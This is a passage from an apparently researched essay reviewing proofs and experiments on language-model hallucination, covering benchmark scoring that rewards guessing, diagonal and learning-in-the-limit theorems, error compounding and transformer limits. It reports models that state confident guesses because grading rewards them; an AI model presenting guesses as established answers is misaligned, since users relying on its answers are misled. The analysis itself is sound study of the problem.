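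Kalai and colleagues grant that an architecture can add errors of its own. A trigram model, the dominant design of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end in "completely out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for both. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Anyone who blames the transformer architecture for errors would need a similar result about transformers.

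Training can fix letter-counting errors that might appear to come from the network's design. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The network receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as V3 and trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly.

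### Why assistants need not hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They point out that a program combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a program is far less useful than a chatbot, so it shows only that errors are avoidable in principle. More importantly, the theorem puts no limit on post-training, which can reward a model for abstaining even if this makes it a worse imitation of human text. A truthful assistant should be poorly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

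Charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect because calibration on multiple-choice answers is not the same as δ. Assistants still hallucinate, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls hallucination "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

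Abstaining on an unseen birthday would not count as under-generation, since the network has no good answer to give. Abstaining would be a failure if the assistant could have looked the date up. This partly supports the lone-network reading. Training can stop a network from inventing a date, but the network cannot supply a date missing from its training text without an outside source.

### Why grading rewards guessing

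Post-training can teach assistants to abstain, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best choice. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1/365 chance of scoring if it names a date and no chance if it abstains. A search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still gives the model a better chance of a point whenever the search finds nothing.

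"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its grading instructions give an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may well score lower than hallucinating.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what such grading hides. Kalai and colleagues ran two 2025 OpenAI models on it, first with no instructions about scoring, and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. The table gives percentages of all questions.

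| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both models are told that guessing carries no penalty. That note in the prompt cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined from 63% to under 2% with no change to its weights, so neither the architecture nor the weights had fixed its balance between false answers and missing ones.

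GPT-5-mini had also mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. It got 43% right of the questions it chose to answer, which is still a poor record for someone who wants to rely on its answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, in each question, and to penalise errors so that a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. This is positive when q/(1 − q) is greater than L. To make the break-even point fall at q = t, set

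L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. The 2025 paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds, but the formula in the *Nature* version gives 3. With a penalty of 3, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

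The *Nature* paper also tests whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has a model answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagree. Kalai and colleagues applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check cut right answers by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Their scores imply that it cut wrong answers by between 10 and 32 points. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42% and wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the check makes every model look worse. When the prompt stated the rule, it improved every model's score, whether or not errors carried a penalty. (Where they carried none, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

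The check did trade one failure for the other, as the Chomsky essay would predict, but it did so at a favourable rate and used only the model itself. Telling the models the penalty was not enough on its own. All four abstained more when the penalty was higher, but without the check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Even with better incentives at test time, they still overestimated their chances of being right.

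The experiment also cannot show that new scoring rules would lead developers to build more reliable models. That claim rests on the plausible assumption that developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly to raise benchmark scores. A stronger test would reward abstention during training, as experiments described in a later section do. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the guessing comes from what people reward and is not "architectural" under any of the four readings. Aaronson also attributed ChatGPT's evasiveness about Mars to what people reward, which in that case was avoiding an answer.

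### Questions that every program gets wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concerns a much broader limit, which applies to every language model that runs as a computer program. It treats a model as a program that returns one output for each question, and the truth as a function f that gives each question's only correct answer. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's answer on some question.

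Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some class, at every stage of their training, as the rows of a table, and all possible questions as its columns. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on down the diagonal:

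| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the answer to the nth question is instead defined to contradict all of the first n models, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument does not depend on attention layers, training data or prompts. It also implies that no model is guaranteed to remove all its errors by checking its own work.

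Xu and colleagues construct a truth that disagrees with the models, and so prove that no model can learn every conceivable truth. They infer that real models must hallucinate about the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This does not follow, because facts about the real world, such as which cities are capitals, were not chosen to contradict a model.

They do offer some natural examples of questions that are too hard, such as listing every string of n letters that can be made from the letters a and b. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 of them, and each extra letter doubles the number, so any model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n must eventually fail. But people cannot write out such lists either, and a chatbot that stops early has not hallucinated in the ordinary sense. Some of their other examples depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

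Their definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever the correct answer is something else, although they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their theorem therefore means that for every program there is a possible truth on which it will either give a false answer (over-generation) or fail to give the right one (under-generation). Of these proofs, this one comes closest to the Chomsky essay's claim that the programs always over-generate or under-generate. It confirms only the weak form of the computability reading, that no program answers every question correctly.

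Xu and colleagues also exempt models that draw on outside knowledge, which would support reading their result as a limit on the network alone. But the exemption holds only for sources that bring in new information about the truth, such as a person or a measuring instrument. A model with a fixed database is still a program, so the diagonal argument applies to the two together.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) study how often the errors occur. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that a single set of correct answers can make every possible program wrong on infinitely many questions. But an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose that people ask one question half the time, another a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model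 that knows the first twenty answers and gets everything else wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user will meet one less than once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed. Their proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores the answers it has seen to questions up to a certain length and returns a blank for everything else. Very long questions are rare, and with enough data the program will have seen nearly all the short ones. Its only errors are blanks, so it never states a falsehood.

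The memoriser needs an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters, and the training data may need to include almost every one that people might type. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the program. They use it to show that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and diagonal arguments do not explain it. This refutes the inference Xu and colleagues drew, but it does not show that developers can make errors rare with the text they have.

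Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can manage with much less data unless it assumes something about language or the world. A model trained on a realistic amount of text therefore has to rely on patterns. Patterns work for grammar and arithmetic, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate still applies to any base model that fits its text well.

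## Proofs about the trade-off between valid and varied output

A model that writes only the birthdays it has read makes no errors, but it also produces nothing new. Since 2024, computer scientists and mathematicians have studied whether a learner can avoid both failures. A learner has validity if it eventually produces only strings that belong to the target set, and breadth if it covers much or all of that set. Over-generation is a loss of validity, while a loss of breadth is a kind of under-generation called mode collapse, in which the output shrinks to a small part of the target set. This theory is the closest to a formal version of the Chomsky essay's claim that language models cannot balance creativity with constraint.

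### Naming a language and generating from it

The theory starts from a game that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks a target from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The opponent then shows the learner the target's strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every one. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target "in the limit" if from some point on it always names the right one. Nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right or which strings are outside the target.

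Suppose numbers stand in for strings, the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 6 and of 12, and the first examples are 12, 24 and 36. All three candidates fit. A cautious learner continues with multiples of 12, such as 48, because they belong to all three. A bold learner that assumes the multiples of 2 might say 38, which is an error if the target is the multiples of 6 or of 12. But if the target is the multiples of 2, the cautious learner uses only a sixth of the valid numbers.

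In this family the dilemma is temporary. If the target is the multiples of 6, the opponent must eventually show a number such as 18, which rules out the multiples of 12. A learner that always names the smallest remaining candidate eventually names the right one. This works even if the list contains the multiples of every whole number, because the learner can name the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples, and that divisor can fall only finitely many times.

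For other families, the opponent can keep the learner from ever settling. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a family that contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upwards. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upwards", since the examples might continue like this forever. The opponent then shows −1 and more positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. Over the whole game the opponent shows every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses.

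Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some simple families, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which families allow it. Roughly, every candidate must have a finite subset that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate inside it. The set of all integers has no such subset, because any finite set of integers has a lowest member and is therefore contained in one of the candidates "from −i upwards".

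Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the learner's task in *Language Generation in the Limit*. After each example, the learner has to produce a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the target and has not yet appeared among the examples. This is easy with the integers, since the learner can always give a number larger than any it has seen. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable family, meaning every family whose members can be put in a numbered list. A learner can therefore keep producing valid new strings forever without finding out what the target is.

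### How the algorithm stays valid

If the learner simply uses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples, it may go on making errors forever. This can happen when a candidate listed before the target contains the whole target and other strings, because no example will rule that candidate out.

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method takes the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain all the examples. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The critical candidates therefore form a chain, each inside the one before, and the method produces a new string from the last and smallest. With the list "multiples of 2, of 6, of 12" and the examples 12, 24 and 36, all three candidates are critical, so the method continues with 48.

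This works because a candidate listed before the target drops out once the opponent shows a member of the target that the candidate lacks. After finitely many steps, the only earlier candidates left contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. The smallest critical candidate is then either the target or a subset of it, so every string in it is valid.

The method never detects that it has reached the target, so it keeps moving down the chain. In some families, its guesses keep getting thinner, and the share of the target that its output covers shrinks toward zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early stage, when the guesses are too large, to hallucination, and the later stage to mode collapse. They asked whether every valid method must give up breadth in this way.

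### When full breadth is impossible

Charikar and Pabbaraju used sets of integers to show that a generator cannot always reach a point where it can stop looking at examples and produce everything still missing from the target, with at most finitely many errors. The opponent again starts with 0, 1, 2, 3. Since the target might be "from 0 upwards", a successful generator must eventually have a plan, meaning the output it would produce if it stopped looking, that contains only finitely many negative numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and continues until the plan contains only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers. But at the end of each stage the plan leaves out infinitely many of them, so the generator never reaches a point where it could safely stop looking. The proof covers every possible generator, including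 randomised ones that need to succeed only slightly more than half the time.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) replaces the opponent's chosen order with random samples from a distribution that covers the whole target, which is more like real training data. A generator is consistent, the paper's term for valid, if the probability that it could output anything false or already seen tends to zero as the number of samples grows. It has breadth if the probability that it could output every unseen member of the target tends to one. The paper proves that for any family that learners cannot identify in Gold's sense, no generator in a very broad class has both properties for every target.

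The class consists of generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. It includes any system that writes one token at a time, however much finite computation it does before each token, and even if it calls a code interpreter. The proof shows that a generator with both properties could be used to identify the target. Its possible outputs would eventually match the target, so a program could compare them with each candidate and find the right one. But random samples do not make an unidentifiable family identifiable, so no generator in the class can have both properties for such a family.

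Under the theorem's definition, a model is inconsistent if it can produce an error, however improbable that error is. A standard language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so a program that samples from its unaltered probabilities has complete breadth and is inconsistent by definition. The theorem adds nothing about such a model, and it does not bound how often errors appear, although the bound for facts that appear only once does set a rate. The theorem is more informative about systems that exclude some strings altogether, for instance by always picking the most probable token.

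Allowing even one error can make a large difference. Charikar and Pabbaraju also consider a family containing the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all the others. No learner can identify which of these sets is the target. But a generator that ignores the examples and lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on will cover the whole target and make at most one error.

### Breadth as a fraction

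Complete coverage is a severe demand. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked instead how large a fraction of the target a valid generator can cover. List the target's strings in a fixed order as k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of strings in the target that the generator ever produces. The lower density of O is

lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N

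Density is the lowest level to which the covered fraction keeps returning as N grows. The original algorithm can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a valid algorithm with a density of at least 1/8 for every countable family. Later that year, they raised the bound to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

No algorithm can guarantee covering more than half of the target's strings, even if it knows the target from the start. The opponent can always show the first unused string on the list, and so claim half of them before the generator does. By this measure, requiring valid output does not reduce the breadth an algorithm can guarantee. If the opponent shows only part of the target, with a density of α, the algorithm still covers at least α/2.

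An example with integers shows how a generator can avoid becoming ever more cautious. Suppose the opponent shows −1, −2, −3 and so on, with positive numbers in between. A generator that never goes below the lowest number it has seen will never produce a new negative number. Suppose instead that it tries the next number down once each time the examples reach a new low. If the target is all integers from −5 upwards, it errs exactly once, when −5 appears and it tries −6. If the target is all the integers, every such attempt is valid, and it produces −2, −3, −4 and so on before the opponent does.

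Kleinberg and Wei's general algorithm is far more complicated, but it also keeps returning to broader guesses while overshooting only finitely many times. They proved that for some families, a valid algorithm that names a candidate at each step can't always keep its guesses broad. At best, its guesses keep moving between the full target and arbitrarily thin parts of it forever.

This is consistent with the impossibility proofs because the gambling generator needs a continuing supply of examples. If the examples stopped, there would be no new lows and the generator would stop gambling. Density counts everything a generator produces over an endless game, whereas the impossibility proofs concern what it could produce from some moment on without further examples.

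### Holes in particular places

A high overall density can hide large gaps. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei give the example of the whole numbers with the stretch from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k removed for every k. The gap at 1,024 is 11 numbers long, and the one at about a million is 21. The gaps grow without limit, but their share of the numbers shrinks toward zero, so the density is still 1. A chatbot could similarly cover most of what people write but leave out an entire subject.

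To detect such gaps, Kleinberg and Wei use lower Banach density, which measures the fraction covered in every sufficiently long stretch of the target. By this measure, for some countable families, every valid generator leaves arbitrarily large regions where it produces almost nothing.

They explain the holes by dividing the target into layers. In a chain of ever smaller candidates inside the target, a layer consists of the strings that belong to one candidate but not to the next smaller one. Those strings become safer to use once the opponent has ruled out the smaller candidate by showing a string from the layer. The opponent can thus take the first string of each layer, leaving the generator at most half of that layer's strings, rounded down. The generator can secure five strings from a stretch of ten in a single layer, but none if the ten are all in different layers.

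Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, determined exactly how much local coverage is possible. When the strings lie along a line, the best achievable local coverage of a target can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and one generator can achieve the best coverage for every target in the family. When the strings are arranged in two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent similar texts as nearby points, the generator that does best on one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer must choose which targets matter most.

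### The case for rare errors

All these generators must eventually stop making errors completely, which is more than people ask of each other. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) ranks the target's strings by importance and gives each a deadline. A string counts towards density only if the generator produces it in time. The paper proves that for some families, every generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, however generous the deadlines.

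The opponent does this by showing examples from a small language for a very long time before adding anything from outside it. A generator that must avoid errors has to stay within the small language, because that may be the whole target, so it misses the deadlines for almost everything else.

Ganju and colleagues then allow errors whose share of the output shrinks towards zero. This restores the best possible density of 1/2 if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, if the string of rank i is due by step i², the error rate must fall more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. The value of 1/√t is 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million. Looser deadlines allow rarer errors. If the string of rank i is due by step 10i, however, allowing these errors does not restore a density of 1/2.

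This is the kind of trade-off the essay describes, but it is much less severe than the essay suggests. A generator can have the greatest possible breadth while its error rate falls towards zero. It loses its breadth only if it must eventually make no errors at all.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any constant error rate above zero, such as 5%, there is a family for which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower. They proved similar results for every combination of such a rate with a breadth from 0 to 1/2. There is also a family in which, for every algorithm, the opponent can choose a target from which the algorithm never produces a correct string.

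But these families are uncountable, so no numbered list can hold all their members. If every candidate has a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, the family is countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually makes no errors. The hierarchy therefore gives no reason to think that a chatbot must err at 5% or any other fixed rate.

### What negative examples change

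Most of the difficulty comes from the lack of negative examples. Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography distinguishes a "text", which lists the members of a language, from an "informant", which presents both members and non-members and labels each string accordingly. With an informant, the learner can succeed using the simple method that failed earlier, naming the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the target on some string, and the label on that string eventually rules it out. After 12, 24 and 36, the single label "30 is not a member" rules out both the multiples of 6 and the multiples of 2.

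Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator given both positive and negative examples can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable family. They concluded that feedback in post-training could both reduce hallucination and limit mode collapse. Charikar and Pabbaraju studied a version in which the generator can query at each step whether a string is in the target, and they likewise compared it to learning from human feedback.

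Asking a few feedback questions may not help a learner much. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that a fixed number of questions never lets a learner generate validly from a family it could not handle without them. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) finds that in a finite family, each question helps only as much as removing one candidate in the worst case. With 1,000 candidates and ten questions, the learner may still need as many examples as it would for the hardest 990 candidates without any questions.

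The proofs also assume that the labels are correct. Labels from a program that runs code and tests the result come close to meeting this assumption, but human ratings may not, as the simulated shop experiment showed. When feedback rewards pleasing answers, the learner learns which strings people like rather than which are valid.

### How far the results apply to chatbots

None of these theorems puts a bound on how many examples "eventually" requires, and it may be more than the world contains. A generator whose density is zero in the limit could still cover the first trillion strings well. The proofs also show only that some target in a family forces the trade-off. Nobody has shown that English, or the set of true statements, is such a target, so finding out how repetitive released models are requires measurement.

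The impossibility proofs fit chatbots better than the density results do in one respect. The generators that cover half the target in the density results keep adjusting as new examples arrive, whereas a chatbot stops receiving examples after training.

Generators in the basic game can produce any valid string, whereas chatbots also answer questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their result to prompts but found a limitation. If two languages both contain every string that begins with "a" and differ only in strings that begin with "b", a learner that has seen only strings beginning with "a" cannot tell how to continue the prompt "b", however many examples it has seen. The basic game also requires an output at every step, so a generator can under-generate by producing too narrow a range of strings but not by abstaining. The theorems therefore do not apply to the essay's complaint that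 ChatGPT declined to take a position on Mars.

The factual charge also differs from the number examples, where the trouble comes from one candidate lying wholly inside another. Suppose each candidate is a complete and consistent account of the facts, which contains either the statement or its denial for every possible statement. Two different accounts must disagree about something, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, so each contains a sentence that the other lacks. No candidate lies inside another, so Angluin's condition holds, and a learner could in principle identify the truth from true sentences alone. Real text is very far from complete because people seldom write down what is not the case, but when they do, they give a model some of the negative information that Gold's learners never receive.

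Kleinberg and Wei point out that the impossibility results are "architecture-independent". The results assume no limit on the generator's computing power, so replacing the transformer with another network would not avoid them. They come closest to the text-fitting reading of "architectural", because the difficulty lies in learning from positive examples alone, and a person who had to learn that way would face it too.

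Many cognitive scientists have applied Gold's theorem to people, although scholars disagree about what it shows. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that if children learn language without negative information, they must have an innate ability that keeps them from settling on a language that is too large. In the game, such an ability shortens the list of candidates, perhaps to a family that a learner can identify. A network's design and training might also shorten the list, by making some languages much harder for it to learn than others. If Chomsky and his co-authors are right that networks learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, the networks lack this particular help.

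## Arguments and tests aimed at the transformer and word-by-word generation

The proofs about fitting text and learning from examples apply to any network. Other critics blame the transformer or the practice of generating text one token at a time. A network without attention can generate text one token at a time, and a transformer can generate tokens in any order, so experimenters can change either feature and keep the other.

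### Whether errors compound

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write word by word must fail on long texts. Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong, and a single wrong token spoils the text. A text of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, this comes to 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that current models write many pages of coherent text, which would be very unlikely if the formula described them.

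The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across texts. If a model instead makes no errors in half its texts and gets 2% of the tokens wrong in the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but half of the texts are correct however long they are.

GPT-5's failures seem to depend much more on which task it is given than on random errors along the way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at a constant random rate,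 it would have succeeded all six times on only about 2% of the tasks at its horizon, and on at most 7% of even the shortest tasks in that range.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that a text's coherence depends on a few key tokens. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 could spoil a text, and each went wrong 1% of the time, about 40% of such texts would be right. But if longer texts have proportionally more key tokens, this slows the decay without stopping it. Uneven errors can also make the problem worse. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that in two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, errors in sentence probabilities grew with length faster than the average error per token would predict.

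LeCun also assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how errors spread by asking three assistants 200 short factual questions each. They picked out 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The assistants did not correct the error in any of these answers. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

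Early errors therefore spread. But a different wrong fact reduced the later errors about as much as the right one did. When the researchers asked the same questions afresh, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. For these obscure questions, the first error came from missing knowledge, and generating the words in a different order would not have supplied it.

Arithmetic gives LeCun's argument better support. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, so mistakes in the earlier digits should not affect it. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that two models failed at the last digit when they wrote out the whole product, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that after writing a wrong number, a model may continue as if its task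 were to write a wrong number.

Still, models now finish far longer tasks than they did when LeCun made the argument. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one long task.

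Lowering e can always reconcile the formula with such results. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the human working time, a horizon eight times as long requires an error rate about eight times lower. But then the formula sets no limit on what models can do. To establish a limit, LeCun would need to show why e cannot keep falling, which the formula does not do.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human working times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

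METR's agents also use tools and can see whether a program they wrote has failed, so the long horizons do not show that a network can recover from its errors on its own. Progress is harder to establish on tasks where nothing signals a mistake. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

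### Looking up one fact through another

Kalai and colleagues proved that a trigram model must make certain errors because it sees only the previous two words. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) looked for a comparable proof about transformers. They considered questions that require using one fact to look up another, which mathematicians call composing two functions. For example, the prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and asks, "What is the profession of John's mother?"

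The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. But Faye cannot talk to Grace, so she does not know whose profession matters and has to send Xavier the whole list. With n people and n possible professions, the list takes n log₂ n bits.

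A transformer layer is in a similar position. Each of its H attention "heads" passes information to the token "John" as a weighted average of what is at the other tokens. Everything a head passes on from the list of professions fits into d + 1 numbers of p bits each. So a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, roughly the dimensions of the 2020 model GPT-3, the left side is 198,144 bits. The proof therefore applies only when the prompt lists more than about 14,400 people. Peng and colleagues also prove that, averaged over random lists and questions, the layer errs with a probability of at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the shortfall in bits. This lower bound is about 18% for 30,000 people and never exceeds a third.

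A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can bring "Helen" to John's position and the second can then look up Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not hold for several layers, and large language models have dozens. They suspected that the weakness persists, and gave examples from January 2024 in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard failed. In one, Alice is Bob's younger sister, Bob is Tim's elder brother, and the question is whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three models answered yes, though these facts are not enough to tell.

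This is over-generation, because the model should have said there was not enough information. But the theorem cannot explain it, because the example has three people, not thousands. Failures on questions that combine two facts have also declined in newer models (see the section on factual measurements).

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a limit similar to that of Peng and colleagues for one layer of a state-space model, which has no attention and carries forward a running summary of the text. This kind of limit is therefore not specific to transformers, so the theorem of Peng and colleagues does not support the transformer reading of "architectural".

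Writing out the intermediate step also solves the original problem. A model that first writes "John's mother is Helen" then only has to look up Helen. For long chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). The constant in their proof is 1/100, so for the layer in the example the bound is less than one step until n is about two billion.

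A further theorem covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. Peng and colleagues show that such a transformer can process a prompt of N tokens with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of N. Some problems probably need more memory, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal, but this conjecture, called L ≠ NL, is unproven. If it is true, no such transformer can solve all sufficiently large cases of these problems in one pass. The theorem gives no threshold for "sufficiently large", and it does not cover a model that gains memory by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

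Peng and colleagues offered the theorem as an explanation for results in *Faith and Fate* (2023), which tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The models' performance fell rapidly as the tasks required more successive steps. The theorem fits that pattern, but a model might also fail at long multiplication because it never learned the method, as Marcus suspected of Minerva.

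### Tasks that need more computation than one pass allows

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a broader argument in *Hallucination Stations*, based on computing time. They conclude that language models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that someone else has carried them out correctly. They extend this conclusion to agents, which are systems that use a model to act on their own.

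The premise about a single pass is sound. In each attention layer, a transformer compares every pair of tokens in the prompt, so its work grows roughly as the square of the prompt's length. A 1,000-token prompt requires about a million comparisons. If every method of solving some problem takes at least N³ steps for a prompt of N tokens, a 1,000-token prompt can describe a case that needs a billion steps. Ignoring constant factors such as the number of layers, no training can make one pass do that much work with a million comparisons.

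But a model makes another pass for every token it writes, and each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. By the same rough accounting, writing about 44,000 tokens of working would bring the total to a billion comparisons. Written working therefore provides the loop that Manning found missing, although it is slow. Some tasks will still require more working than a model has time to write, but every computer and every person also has limited time.

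A model that runs out of computation also doesn't have to state a falsehood. It can answer that the task is too large, just as it can answer "I don't know" to the questions in the computability proof of Xu and colleagues. If it presents a guess as a finished calculation, it is over-generating because it fails to detect its limit or because its training rewarded guessing. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. For example, checking a proposed factorisation only requires multiplying two numbers, while finding the factors can be very hard. An agent can also run the check in an ordinary program, so the limit on checking applies at most to the network alone.

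Replacing the transformer would not help either. A state-space model does less computation per pass on a long prompt, because it updates a fixed-size summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. If a lack of computation per pass caused hallucination, we would expect state-space models to hallucinate more than transformers.

### Transformers compared with state-space models

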